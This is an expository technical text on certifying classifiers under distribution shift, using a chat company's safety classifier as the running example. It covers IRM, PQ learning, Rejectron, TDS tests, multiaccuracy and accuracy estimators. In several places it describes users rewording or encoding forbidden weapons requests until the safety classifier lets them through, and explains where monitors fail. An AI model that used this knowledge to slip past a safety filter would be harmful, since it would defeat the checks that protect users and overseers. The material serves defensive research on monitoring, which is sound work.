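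This proves that a bad solution can satisfy the training objective almost perfectly, but not that training usually finds it. Arjovsky and colleagues report that two environments were often enough in their experiments, although they had no guarantee for non-linear features. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, found failures in much simpler problems. They show that the practical version of IRM, which replaces the strict condition with a penalty, can miss natural invariances in problems modelled on the original examples. It can then do worse on new environments than ordinary training, and it is very sensitive to which samples it receives.

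More environments also help only if they vary in the right ways. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two causes and two symptoms of skin cancer. The source populations differ only in the average of the first cause. In the target, the averages of both causes and one symptom shift by t. Each of the eight feature sets that include the first cause predicts the outcome equally well across all the source populations. An older method, invariant causal prediction, keeps only the feature common to all eight sets, the first cause, and its target error grows without limit as t grows.

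In this example, IRM gives the same predictor as ordinary training, with a mean squared error of 1/3 + t²/9 on the target. A predictor that uses both causes and the unchanged symptom, but ignores the shifted symptom, has an error of 1/2 for every t. This invariant predictor is far better at t = 3, where its error is 0.5 and IRM's is 1.33, but slightly worse at t = 1, where IRM's error is 0.44. Kostin and colleagues note that ordinary training often beats invariant methods on realistic benchmarks, partly because ignoring shifted features can increase error when the shift is small, and partly because the available sources do not identify the invariant features. They also state that no amount of source data alone can determine whether a set of features is invariant between the source and the target.

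### Choosing between candidates with a few target labels

Kostin and colleagues therefore study a developer who has partial causal knowledge and a few labelled target examples. The causal knowledge supplies a list of candidate feature sets. The developer trains one linear predictor per set on source data, then uses the target labels to choose among the predictors. The procedure first discards every predictor that differs too much from one trained on target data alone. It then combines the remaining predictors and repeatedly discards those too far from the combination.

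Let p be the number of features, n the number of labelled target examples and ε* the excess target error of the best candidate, relative to the best linear predictor for the target. Their Theorem 3.1 states that, with probability at least 1 − α, the procedure's excess target error is at most the smaller of

C (p + log(1/α)) / n and ε* + Δ_max + 3r,

where C is a constant. The first quantity is what the developer could guarantee from target data alone, so the candidates never make the guarantee much worse. In the second, r is the error from having a limited source sample, and Δ_max is the largest gap between the best candidate and any other that the procedure might fail to reject. If the candidates are far apart, Δ_max can be 0.

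The theorem applies to linear regression with squared error. The features, labels and coefficients must be bounded, and no feature may be close to a linear combination of the others in either domain. The number of target labels must be at least of order p log(p/α), but it need not grow as the developer demands a smaller excess error, provided that a good candidate exists and the others are clearly worse.

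Causal knowledge helps less when the candidate predictors have similar errors. If two candidates' errors differ by Δ and there are fewer than about 1/Δ target labels, then even with unlimited source data, every algorithm has at least some fixed probability of an excess error of Δ/8 or more on some pair of source and target. In the skin cancer example, the gap between ordinary training and the better invariant predictor is 0.83 at t = 3, so a few labels are enough to tell them apart. At t = 1.3 the gap is only 0.021, and it takes on the order of 50 labels. Choosing a predictor is therefore easier under large shifts, because fewer labels are needed to detect the wrong one's errors.

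Dwork and colleagues reach a less encouraging result for a general hypothesis class. They assume only that some classifier in H has a small error on each of k source domains. Their learner discards the classifiers that do badly on any source domain and picks one of the rest. On a new target, it is guaranteed to do about as well as the worst remaining classifier, so the guarantee is empty if one of them is always wrong there. They show that no stronger guarantee is possible without an assumption relating the domains, since data from k identical hospitals may provide no information about a very different one.

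The number of source labels this requires is proportional to k times the VC dimension of H. If the comparison also includes classifiers that fail on a share γ of the source domains, the factor k drops to about 1/γ, so with 1,000 hospitals and γ = 5% it falls from 1,000 to 20. In the worst case, a labelled sample from the target reduces the requirement only when it is nearly large enough to train a classifier on target data alone. For a VC dimension of 1,601 and a margin of 5 percentage points, that means several hundred thousand labels, ignoring constants. Kostin and colleagues need far fewer because they start with a list of linear predictors, but causal knowledge from outside the data has to ensure that the list includes a good one.

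## The view that a learner should certify the new data or refuse it

The learners considered so far had to answer every input, even where the source labels gave no evidence about the right answer. In one earlier example, cutoffs of 0.2 and 0.6 both fitted every spring label, and every autumn pair scored between them. The company could not tell which cutoff was right, but it could identify the pairs in doubt, which were those on which the two cutoffs disagreed. If some cutoff is right in both seasons, the company can avoid all mistakes by answering only where all the cutoffs that fit the spring labels agree, and sending the other pairs to a human reviewer.

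The argument for refusal generalises this example. A bound that holds for every target has to be large, because the classifier will do badly on some of them. But the company faces only one target, and the unlabelled inputs from that target may show that it is manageable. A learner that inspects those inputs can certify its answers when the inputs look safe and refuse when they don't. It doesn't have to assume in advance that the density ratio or the discrepancy is small.

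### Refusing individual inputs

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, call their version PQ learning, after their letters P for the source and Q for the target. A PQ learner receives labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs. It returns a classifier h and a selector g, which decides for each input whether h may answer. Whatever the source and target, and whichever classifier in a known class H is the true labelling rule, two conditions must hold with high probability:

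- Accuracy: the probability that a target input is accepted and h mislabels it is at most ε.
- Rejection: the probability that g refuses a source input is at most ε.

Without the second condition, a learner could succeed by refusing everything. The condition limits refusals on the source because no limit on target refusals could hold for every target. If all autumn users wrote in an unknown code, the learner would be correct to refuse all their inputs. The refusal rate on the target is at most ε plus the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities of any one set of inputs under the two input distributions. If 5% of autumn traffic is entirely new and the rest keeps its old proportions, this distance is 5%.

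The learner has to see target inputs before it fixes the selector. Suppose users discover one wording of a forbidden request that the classifier passes, and thousands of them copy it. Each copy looks like ordinary spring traffic, so a selector fixed in spring would accept it. But in a batch of autumn traffic, the copies form a dense cluster with no counterpart in spring, and the learner can refuse the whole cluster.

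Goldwasser and colleagues tried this on handwritten letters. They trained classifiers on 56,000 images of eight lowercase letters and built a test set that was half ordinary images and half near-copies of images that a classifier had misread. SelectiveNet, a neural network that learns from source data alone when to abstain, misread the near-copies. A simpler method, which trained a second model to tell source images from target images, made few errors on the target and refused few source images. When the unfamiliar half consisted of capital letters instead, SelectiveNet had an error of only 0.81%, and almost all the images it refused were capitals. Seeing the target in advance therefore mattered most when someone was trying to defeat the classifier.

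### Searching for a classifier that disagrees

The Rejectron algorithm searches for ways h could be wrong on the target and still fit the source. It assumes the realizable case, in which some classifier in H makes no mistakes in either domain.

1. Train a classifier h in H that makes no mistakes on the source sample.
2. Among the classifiers in H that agree with h on the whole source sample, find the one that disagrees with h on the most target inputs not yet refused.
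3. If they disagree on more than a share ε of the target sample, refuse every input on which they disagree and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise stop, and let h answer everything that remains.

The true labelling rule is in H and agrees with h on the source sample, so it is one of the candidates in step 2. If h were still wrong on more than ε of the target sample, the search would find the true rule, or a classifier that disagrees with h even more, and the algorithm would run another round. Each round refuses more than ε of the target sample, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. The algorithm never refuses an example in the source sample, and if H has a finite VC dimension, it will probably refuse few fresh source inputs.

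With n examples from each domain and VC dimension v, the share of fresh source inputs refused is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

(1/n) × [ (2v/ε) × log₂(2n) + log₂(1/δ) ].

For thresholds, where v is 1, a million examples from each season and an ε of 0.1% limit these refusals to about 4.2%. The error on the autumn batch is then at most 0.1%, even if an adversary who knows the classifier and the algorithm chose the batch. For a linear classifier on 1,600 word features, the company would need about 2.5 billion examples from each season to get the same limits on refusals and error.

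A classifier with an error of 0.1% can still miss every dangerous request if these make up 0.1% of traffic. Lowering ε to 0.01% ensures that it wrongly passes at most a tenth of them, but raises the limit on refusals of ordinary traffic to 42%.

Refusing some points can still leave a large error, as the twelve alternating points show. Every source point has label 0, the target points are either all 0 or all 1, and H is the class of thresholds. Suppose that the samples contain all twelve points, that ε is 0.1, and that h answers 0 everywhere. A threshold just above the first target point agrees with h on every source point and disagrees with it on one of the six target points. Rejectron refuses that point, finds no further disagreement, and accepts the other five. If the target labels are all 0, it makes no mistakes. If they are all 1, it is wrong on all five accepted points, an error of 5/6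 over the six target points. The theorem does not cover that case, because no threshold labels all twelve points correctly.

Enlarging H to contain every function on the twelve points makes the assumption true, but some classifier in H then agrees with h on the source and disagrees with it on the entire target. Rejectron therefore cannot safely label any of the six target points, so it refuses them all and makes no mistakes under either labelling.

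### Refusing the whole sample

Step 2 of Rejectron requires an exact solution to a training problem, and for many simple classes no known algorithm finds one in reasonable time. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, therefore proposed a coarser kind of refusal, known as TDS learning. A TDS learner either rejects the whole target sample or accepts it and outputs a classifier for every input. Each of these conditions must hold with high probability:

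- Soundness: if the learner accepts, its classifier has a target error of at most ε. When no classifier in H is perfect in both domains, the limit is ε plus an amount that depends on the joint error λ.
- Completeness: if the source and target have the same input distribution, the learner accepts.

The classical bound already provides a TDS learner of sorts. This learner minimises the source error, estimates the discrepancy from unlabelled inputs, and rejects if the estimate is too large. If it accepts, its target error is at most 2λ + ε. The obstacle is again that the discrepancy is hard to compute, even for halfspaces, which are classifiers that compare a weighted sum of the features with a cutoff.

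On the twelve points with thresholds, the discrepancy is 1/6, so with a tolerance of 0.1 this learner rejects the whole target, whereas Rejectron refused one point. With 100 points of each kind, the discrepancy falls to 0.01 and the learner accepts. Its classifier outputs 0 everywhere and is either always right or always wrong on the target.

### Comparing moments

Klivans and colleagues compare moments, which are averages of products of features, instead of computing the discrepancy. Their method needs a well-behaved source, for example one whose features are independent and follow the standard bell curve, but it assumes nothing about the target inputs. The labels are +1 and −1, and k is a chosen degree.

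1. Compute the average of every product of up to 2k features on the target sample, and reject if any of them differs noticeably from its value under the source.
2. Otherwise fit a polynomial q of degree k to the labelled source examples by least squares, and answer with the sign of q.

Suppose a new encoding makes up 1% of autumn traffic and puts one feature 10 standard deviations above its mean. This moves the feature's average only from 0 to 0.1, but raises its average square from 1 to about 2 and its average fourth power from 3 to about 103, so the learner rejects the sample.

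The squared difference of two polynomials of degree k is a polynomial of degree 2k, so its average is a weighted sum of the moments in step 1. Because these moments match, two such polynomials that are close on the source are also close on the target. The true labelling rule f is not a polynomial, but for suitable classes a lower and an upper polynomial enclose f at every input and have a small average squared gap on the source. This gap is also small on the target, so f is close to the lower polynomial in both domains. The fitted polynomial q is close to f on the source, so it is close to the lower polynomial there. Since both are polynomials, they are also close on the target, and q is therefore close to f on the target. Wherever the sign of q differs from f, their squared difference is at least 1, so the target error is at most their average squared difference on the target.

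For particular source distributions, suitable classes include halfspaces, intersections of several halfspaces, and decision trees. The amount of computation grows quickly with the degree. For example, 100 features have about 4.6 million products of up to four features. For halfspaces whose boundary passes through the origin, Klivans and colleagues give a different test that runs in polynomial time.

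For some classes, the number of examples any TDS learner needs grows exponentially with the number of features. One is the class of monotone functions of yes-or-no features, where changing a feature from no to yes can never change the label from 1 to 0. With p features and an error tolerance of 0.1, a TDS learner needs at least 2^(0.04p) examples from one of the two domains, once p is large enough. At p = 1,000, that is about a trillion examples. The same lower bound applies to learning whether a point lies in an unknown convex set, even if the source data follow a standard bell curve. Without a shift, learning either class takes far fewer examples.

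### Acceptance does not certify the labels

In the realizable case, acceptance certifies a target error of at most ε, but the company cannot verify that this case applies without autumn labels. In general, the moment method guarantees only that the target error is at most 32λ + ε, where λ is the joint error. Once λ is above about 3%, this bound exceeds 1 and places no limit on the error, as happens with the 8% joint error used earlier.

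The factor of 32 comes from the method, but Klivans and colleagues prove that some dependence on λ is unavoidable, using a case in which the two input distributions are identical.

1. Completeness requires the learner to accept, since the inputs have not changed.
2. If the labelling rule has not changed either, λ is 0 and soundness requires a classifier that is nearly always right.
3. If every target label is now reversed, the learner has exactly the same data, so it accepts and outputs the same kind of classifier, which is now nearly always wrong.
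4. The joint error in the second case is 1, because any classifier is wrong on each input in one domain or the other. No guarantee much lower than λ can therefore hold in both cases.

They call the construction contrived because the source labels give too little information about the target. But smaller changes of the same kind are ordinary. If the company rewrites its safety policy in July and users behave as before, a TDS learner must accept the autumn traffic, however many labels the new policy has changed. Goldwasser and colleagues likewise assume a fixed labelling rule. Their example is the legal definition of an illegal image, which depends only on the image. They add that the rule may change if the law does.

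PQ learning's guarantee also weakens if the realizable case fails even slightly. Suppose the company knows only that some classifier in H has an error of at most η in each domain. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no learner can then guarantee that its target error and its source refusal rate are both below √(η/8). In the earlier example, the best cutoff was wrong on 3% of spring pairs and 5% of autumn pairs, so η is 5% and the limit is 7.9%.

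Refusal therefore gets around one of the two theorems of Ben-David and colleagues but not the other. A learner that may refuse can detect the problem and decline when λ is small and the discrepancy is large, but it cannot detect the problem from the inputs when the discrepancy is small and λ is large. This limit also affects the claim by Goldwasser and colleagues that refusal overcomes the hardness result of Ben-David and Urner. In the version of that result described earlier, the class contained only the two constant classifiers, and each was wrong on half of the source, so the assumption behind PQ learning fails. Refusal helps there only when combined with a much stronger assumption about the labels.

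### Two kinds of refusal, equally hard

Rejecting a whole sample seems easier than deciding which inputs to refuse. It is simple to turn a PQ learner into a TDS learner by measuring the fraction of the target sample that its selector refuses. If that fraction is clearly above ε, the learner rejects the sample. Otherwise it accepts, and the total error stays small even if h is wrong on every refused input.

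*Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, May 2026) proves the converse. Any efficient TDS learner that works for every source can be turned into an efficient PQ learner for the same class. If the TDS learner accepts the target sample, its classifier can label every input. If it rejects the sample, the proof extracts information about individual inputs from the rejection.

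1. Start with a sample of m source inputs, which the learner almost always accepts, and replace them one at a time with target inputs. By the end, the probability of acceptance has dropped noticeably.
2. At least one replacement must account for 1/m or more of this drop. Feeding the learner a new input in that position gives a weak test of whether the input came from the source or the target.
3. Use many such tests to sort inputs into regions, running the TDS learner again within each region.
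4. Refuse the regions that contain almost only target inputs. In regions that contain almost only source inputs, any answer will do, because few target inputs fall there. In the remaining regions the TDS learner accepts and supplies a classifier.

"Efficient" here means only that the running time grows polynomially. The number of layers of tests grows with the square of the number of examples the TDS learner needs, so a learner that needs 10,000 examples would lead to hundreds of millions of layers.

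Earlier work had found strong evidence that no efficient PQ learner for halfspaces works for every source, and the equivalence extends this evidence to TDS learners. An efficient learner of either kind that worked for every source would yield an efficient method for learning intersections of many halfspaces, and nobody has found one even for intersections of two. The positive results from 2023 are consistent with this because they assume a particular kind of source. Unlike the limits in the theorems from 2010, this limit is computational. The data contain enough information, but extracting it may take too long.

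Label queries remove the difficulty for halfspaces. Before it sees any target data, the learner may query the label of any point it chooses. In the method of Klivans and colleagues, the learner draws points from a bell curve, multiplies each by its label of +1 or −1, and averages the results. This average approximates the direction of the unknown weights, so the learner can confidently label inputs far from the boundary. It then rescales the remaining source inputs so that a reasonable share of them lie far from the boundary, and repeats until few are left. Unless the whole procedure fails, which has a small probability, the learner correctly labels every input it accepts, whatever the target.

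For a company, this resembles paying reviewers in spring to label invented conversations of kinds that no user has typed yet. The analogy is imperfect because the algorithm needs labels for arbitrary combinations of feature values, many of which may not correspond to any possible conversation, and because it assumes that a halfspace describes the reviewers' judgements exactly.

### Shift multiaccuracy

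In November 2026, Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, separated the part of the error bound that a company can measure from the part it cannot. The shift multiaccuracy error of a classifier h is

M(h) = max over f in H of [ DisT(h, f) − ErrS(f) ].

Each f in H is a candidate for the true labeling function. M(h) is small if every f that fits the source labels well disagrees with h on few target inputs. The formula uses source labels and target inputs but no target labels.

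Two inequalities connect M(h) to the classical bound. Write M_S(h) for the same quantity with disagreement measured on the source, and d_h for the largest value of DisT(h, f) − DisS(h, f) over all f in H. Then

M(h) ≤ M_S(h) + d_h and ErrT(h) ≤ M(h) + λ.

The first inequality holds because, for any f, DisT(h, f) is at most DisS(h, f) + d_h, and DisS(h, f) is at most ErrS(f) + M_S(h). For the second, let h* be the classifier that attains the joint error, so that ErrS(h*) + ErrT(h*) = λ. The target error of h is at most ErrT(h*) + DisT(h, h*), and by definition DisT(h, h*) is at most ErrS(h*) + M(h), so the target error is at most M(h) + λ.

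The company can apply the second inequality to the classifier it already runs. Suppose this classifier uses a cutoff of 0.3. The cutoff of 0.5 classifies 25% of autumn pairs differently, and if the 0.5 cutoff is wrong on 9% of spring pairs, the difference is 16%. If no other cutoff gives a larger difference, M(h) is 16%. Adding the joint error of 8% gives a bound of 24%, compared with 27% from the classical bound. Stavropoulos also proves that M(h) is the smallest number that can be added to λ to give a valid bound for every labelling of the target, so no other use of the same data could improve a bound of this form.

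For the classifier that answers 0 on all twelve points, M(h), the measurable part of the bound, is 1/6 under both labellings. The bound is 1/6 if the target labels are all 0, but if they are all 1, λ is 5/6 and the bound is 1. Only λ distinguishes the case where the classifier succeeds from the one where it fails.

A learner can also train for a small M_S(h), which may require a classifier that answers partly at random. Suppose that reviewers call each text dangerous with probability 0.3 and that H contains only the two constant classifiers. Always answering "harmless" gives an M_S(h) of 0.3, while answering "dangerous" at random 30% of the time lowers it to 0. If nothing changes in autumn, λ is 0.6, so the bound falls from 0.9 to 0.6, but the actual error rises from 30% to 42%. The random classifier protects against labellings that may never occur, so a company that also wants few mistakes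 would have to weigh the better certificate against the higher error.

### Detectors that never see the target

Many practical systems fix their refusal rule before deployment, using source data alone. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) study such detectors in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* The learner trains only on labelled examples of known classes, and must then assign each new input to one of these classes or mark it as unknown. They prove that in several settings no learner can come close to the best available detector for every possible kind of unknown input.

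An example in which known and unknown inputs overlap shows why. Suppose fertiliser questions make up 1% of spring traffic. In one possible autumn, new requests arrive that look nothing like them, so the best detector accepts fertiliser questions. In another, the new requests are worded just like fertiliser questions and greatly outnumber them, so the best detector marks them all as unknown. A detector trained only on spring data has to treat fertiliser questions the same way in both autumns, so it does badly in at least one. Fang and colleagues also find conditions under which detection is learnable, and argue that some practical problems meet them. But those conditions restrict which unknown inputs can occur, and an adversary has a reason to violate them.

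### From halfspaces to large networks

Most of the certificates above apply to halfspaces, decision trees and similar classes. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) gave the first provably efficient TDS algorithms for neural networks. The networks output a number instead of a class. The algorithms assume that the source distribution gives very little probability to extreme inputs, but they assume nothing about the target distribution. For networks with one hidden layer and sigmoid activations, the running time is polynomial if the source inputs are bounded and meet a further condition that keeps rare inputs from dominating the averages of polynomials.

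This is progress, since training even a small network is much harder than fitting a halfspace. But a safety classifier built on a language model has dozens of layers, and nobody has shown that its source inputs meet such conditions. The company could treat the large network's output as a fixed list of features and certify only a simple classifier on top. The guarantee would then depend on simple classifiers on those features having a small joint error. As in the examples with aligned encoders, a change in what the features mean can make that error large without changing the features' distribution.

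### What refusal costs

The completeness condition protects a company from rejection only if the input distribution stays exactly the same. A TDS learner may reject after any shift it can detect, including a harmless one, and with enough traffic it can detect very small shifts. Users' questions change with the news and the school year, so a company could receive a rejection every week. In the moment example, 1% of inputs doubled one of the averages, and the company lost its certificate for the other 99% as well. A small group of users could cause this deliberately. However, Klivans and colleagues' test for halfspaces through the origin can be made to accept any target distribution in a broad bell-shaped family, and *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) presents TDS learners that tolerate moderate shifts.

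PQ learning avoids rejecting all the new data, but it can refuse a large share of inputs from groups that were rare in the source. Chemistry questions rose from 1% of traffic in spring to 20% in autumn. A selector that refused all of them and nothing else would refuse 1% of spring inputs, which an ε of 1% permits, but 20% of autumn inputs. In general, refusals of target inputs with a density ratio of at most B can reach B times the source refusal rate. Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using PQ learning where this would be unfair. Their example is software that infers gender from photographs and makes many more errors on dark-skinned faces, probably because its training images showed mostly light-skinned ones. Refusing to classify those faces could also do harm, and the researchers recommend collecting more representative data or, in some cases, not using machine learning at all.

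Refusal also helps only if the refused cases are then handled safely. If the chat model handles 10 million pairs a day and the selector refuses 5%, human reviewers would have to read 500,000 pairs a day. Blocking every refused response would avoid this work but turn away many harmless users, and letting the responses through would defeat the purpose. The learner also needs a batch of target inputs before it can choose what to refuse. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest running such a check daily and flagging the refused inputs for inspection, but a weapons classifier used this way could flag a dangerous answer the day after the user has read it.

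## The view that real shifts are regular enough to predict accuracy

The guarantees described so far must hold for every labelling their assumptions allow, including labellings that make a classifier wrong on every target input. Many researchers who work with real datasets find this too pessimistic. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (Rosenfeld and Garg, 2023) objects that if the true labelling were the worst possible one, "we'd see exactly 0% test accuracy—and when does that ever happen?" Nobody labels satellite photographs to defeat a particular classifier, and a classifier usually loses only some of its accuracy on new data.

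On this view, researchers should measure how much accuracy a classifier loses under a shift. They can test many classifiers on many shifts for which labels exist, and look for a pattern that predicts target accuracy from the data a company would have. If the pattern holds across hospitals, cameras and years, it probably reflects something about how real distributions change, even if nobody can yet prove it.

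### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and ran over 100,000 evaluations on test sets. For each pair of source and target, they trained models on source data, from nearest-neighbour rules and random forests to large neural networks, and plotted each model's target accuracy against its source accuracy. On many pairs the models fell almost exactly on a line once the researchers had rescaled both axes. The rescaling, called the probit transform and written Φ⁻¹, converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. The line is

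Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + b.

For example, a is about 0.77 and b about −0.29 when the source is CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and the target is CIFAR-10.2, a later attempt to collect similar ones. A model with 95% source accuracy has a rescaled accuracy of 1.645. The formula converts this to 0.98, which corresponds to 84% accuracy on the target. For a model with 90% source accuracy, the predicted target accuracy is 76%.

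The table gives R², the share of the variation in rescaled target accuracy that the line accounts for.

| Source and target | Change | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.2 | Repeated data collection | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet to ImageNet-V2 | Repeated data collection | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10-C Fog | Artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| FMoW satellite images | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
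| iWildCam wildlife photos, pretrained models | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam, models trained from scratch | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

Changing a model's size, the length of its training or the amount of source data moved it along the line relating source accuracy to target accuracy, but not off it. The classical bound does not predict this pattern, since it only limits how far the two accuracies can differ.

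One exception was Camelyon17, in which a model must detect tumour tissue in slides from a hospital that supplied no training data. Models with 95% source accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95% on the new hospital's slides, so the hospital could not have predicted a model's accuracy on its slides from source accuracy alone.

Miller and colleagues offer a simple theory of when a line appears. Each class is a round cloud of points in d dimensions, and the shift moves the clouds' centres partly in a random direction. In high dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction fixed beforehand, so moving the clouds that way hardly affects a linear classifier trained without knowledge of it. The classifiers' rescaled accuracies then deviate from a line by an amount that shrinks as 1/√d. The theory also requires the clouds to keep their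 shape. To test this condition, they added noise to CIFAR-10 photographs. R² was 0.44 when the noise was independent from pixel to pixel and 0.93 when it had the same pattern of correlations as the photographs.

This view therefore replaces a condition on the labels with the assumption that the shift is unrelated to the classifier. Miller and colleagues say that the relationship can break down badly if an adversary who knows the models chooses the direction of the shift. Users who reword a forbidden request until the company's classifier passes it are looking for such a direction.

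### Agreement between networks

The company cannot use the line directly, because finding a and b requires the target accuracy of at least a few models. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way to estimate both without target labels. Their method uses how often two networks give the same answer, which can be counted on unlabelled inputs. Across more than 20 benchmarks and hundreds of networks, agreement lay on a line where accuracy did, and the two lines had nearly the same slope and intercept. Where accuracy did not lie on a line, agreement did not either.

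Their simpler method works as follows.

1. Train several networks on the source and measure the source accuracy of each.
2. For every pair of networks, count how often they agree on source inputs and on target inputs.
3. Rescale these rates with the probit transform and fit a line through them, which gives a and b.
4. If the pairs lie close to the line, put each network's source accuracy into the same formula to predict its target accuracy.

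A refined version, ALine-D, also uses how often the network being assessed agrees with each of the others on the target. A company with only one classifier can save copies of it during training and compare those. On two shifts, this method predicted a network's accuracy during training with average errors of 2.2 and 3.6 percentage points.

The agreement line and the accuracy line don't always match. For CIFAR-10.2, the agreement line has a slope of 0.839 and an intercept of −0.226, so it predicts 88% target accuracy for a model with 95% source accuracy, four points more than the accuracy line predicts.

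Baek and colleagues admit that they know of no prior reason why the lines should coincide. The lines generally don't coincide for random forests and other classifiers that are not neural networks. Step 4 would have given a useful warning on Camelyon17, where R² was 0.26 for accuracy and 0.23 for agreement. But it tests only the part of the assumption that concerns inputs. Reversing every target label would leave all the agreement rates unchanged, so step 4 would not detect it.

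### Counting the unsure answers

Garg and colleagues proved that target accuracy is not identifiable without further assumptions, and in the same paper they proposed an estimator called average thresholded confidence (ATC). ATC needs only one classifier and a measure of its confidence, such as the probability it gives to its chosen label.

1. Find the threshold t at which the share of held-out source examples with confidence below t equals the source error.
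2. Count the share of target inputs with confidence below t, and report it as the target error.

The company's classifier got 80 of 2,000 spring pairs wrong. Suppose its 80 least confident answers are those with confidence below 0.70, so t is 0.70. If 9,000 of 100,000 autumn pairs fall below 0.70, the estimated autumn error is 9%. The company can use any of the common confidence measures. *On Orderings of Probability Vectors and Unsupervised Performance Estimation* (Maaz, Qiao and colleagues, 2023) shows that only the ranking of the inputs matters, and that with two classes the common measures all rank them identically.

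The 80 unsure answers need not be the 80 wrong ones. Perhaps 50 of them are wrong and 30 are right, in which case the classifier also made 30 mistakes with high confidence. The threshold makes these two groups of 30 cancel out in spring. The autumn estimate is correct only if they cancel out again, that is, if

number of confident mistakes = number of unsure but correct answers.

This equation is the unstated assumption behind ATC. Suppose that 4,000 of the 9,000 unsure autumn answers are correct. The 9% estimate is then right if the classifier also made 4,000 confident mistakes. If it made 5,000 more, by confidently passing encoded weapons requests as harmless, the true error is 14% but the estimate is still 9%.

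Garg and colleagues prove that ATC estimates accuracy correctly in a simplified model with one reliable and one unreliable feature, no matter how much the unreliable feature's relation to the label changes. But ATC can overestimate accuracy if the reliable feature takes a narrower range of values in the target domain.

In the paper's experiments, ATC was much more accurate than earlier estimators. Its average error was 0.8 percentage points on natural variants of ImageNet (a large collection of labelled photographs), 1.6 on Amazon reviews, and 7.1 on online comments that classifiers had to label as toxic or not. The estimates were worst when the target contained new subgroups of the old classes, such as dog breeds missing from the training data. Requests for a weapon that are phrased in a new way are also a new subgroup of this kind. On the LIVING-17 benchmark, the average error was 4.2 points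 with familiar subgroups and 11.4 with new ones. On NONLIVING-26, it rose from 10.3 to 18.3.

Baek and colleagues compared ATC with their own method. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

| Target | ALine-D | ATC |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.2 | 3.93 | 4.35 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 2.06 | 1.14 |
| Satellite images (FMoW) | 1.30 | 1.53 |
| Cell images (RxRx1) | 0.27 | 2.97 |
| Tumour slides (Camelyon17) | 5.47 | 11.93 |
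| Wildlife photos (iWildCam) | 4.95 | 12.12 |

Later work added other signals. Deng, Suh and colleagues (2023) noticed in *Confidence and Dispersity Speak* that a classifier that makes many errors often assigns most inputs to a few classes, so they combined its confidence with how evenly its predictions were spread across classes. For a network that identified 200 bird species, ATC scores accounted for 35% of the variation in accuracy across 95 corrupted test sets, while the combined measure accounted for 99%. The spread is informative when the true classes are fairly balanced. It would be of little use to the company, because even a perfect classifier would label almost all of its inputs harmless.

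### A bound from a hostile critic

None of these estimates is an upper bound on error, which a safety argument needs. Rosenfeld and Garg developed such a bound and tested how often it and the earlier estimates were at least as high as the true error.

They assume that source and target share a labelling rule r that gives each input a definite label. For any two classifiers h and g, define the disagreement discrepancy as

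Δ(h, g) = DisT(h, g) − DisS(h, g).

Since disagreeing with r means making a mistake, ErrT(h) = ErrS(h) + Δ(h, r). The company does not know r, but it can train a critic g that agrees with h on spring pairs and disagrees with h on as many autumn pairs as possible. If Δ(h, r) is no larger than Δ(h, g), then with probability at least 1 − δ,

ErrT(h) ≤ ErrS(h) + Δ(h, g) + √( (m + 4n) log(1/δ) / (2mn) ),

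where the first two terms are measured on m labelled source examples and n target inputs.

Suppose the company uses a cutoff of 0.3 and the most hostile critic is the cutoff of 0.5, which disagrees with it on 10% of spring pairs and 25% of autumn pairs. With 2,000 spring pairs, 100,000 autumn pairs and 95% confidence, the bound is the 4% spring error, plus the 15-point rise in disagreement, plus 5.5 points for sampling error, or 24.5%. The assumption about the critic replaces the classical bound's joint error λ, which the company could not measure.

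The argument for the assumption is that labelling rules are usually simple. Rosenfeld and Garg look for critics among linear functions of the network's learned features, and cite evidence that such functions can classify well even after large shifts. If h would have low target error under every simple rule that fits the source, they consider a low true error more likely than a very complicated true rule.

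This reasoning works for one of the two constructions of Ben-David and colleagues but not the other. In the example where all autumn scores lay between 0.2 and 0.6, the cutoff of 0.6 serves as the critic for a cutoff of 0.2, and the bound is 100%, which is correct. On the twelve alternating points, the largest discrepancy any threshold reaches against the classifier that answers 0 everywhere is only 1/6. If the target labels are all 1, that classifier's error is 100%, and the bound is far too low. Rosenfeld and Garg would reply that we shouldn't expect a rule in practice to switch back and forth eleven times along a line.

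They also acknowledge that, apart from sampling error, assuming the critic is hostile enough is equivalent to assuming that the true error does not exceed the bound it yields. The proof therefore adds little support of its own, and the evidence for the bound has to come from experiments.

Those experiments covered 11 image datasets, including satellite photographs and tumour slides, and several training methods. The table leaves out networks trained to make source and target data look alike. Logits are the scores a network gives to each label before it converts them to probabilities.

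| Method | Average gap between predicted and true error | Share of predictions at or above the true error |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.6 points | 12% |
| ATC | 6.7 points | 30% |
| Critic using features | 28.1 points | 100% |
| Critic using logits | 15.0 points | 98.9% |
| Critic using logits, no sampling term | 8.3 points | 76% |

ATC was too optimistic in 70% of cases, by an average of 8.4 points, so a company that treated its output as an upper bound on error would usually have been wrong. The earlier estimators tended to be most optimistic where the true error was highest. The critic's bound was nearly always high enough, and it stayed informative even when accuracy fell by as much as 70 points. But the version that never failed overstated the error by 28 points on average. With that gap, a classifier with a true error of 5% would get a bound of 33%, which may be correct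 but is too loose for most safety arguments.

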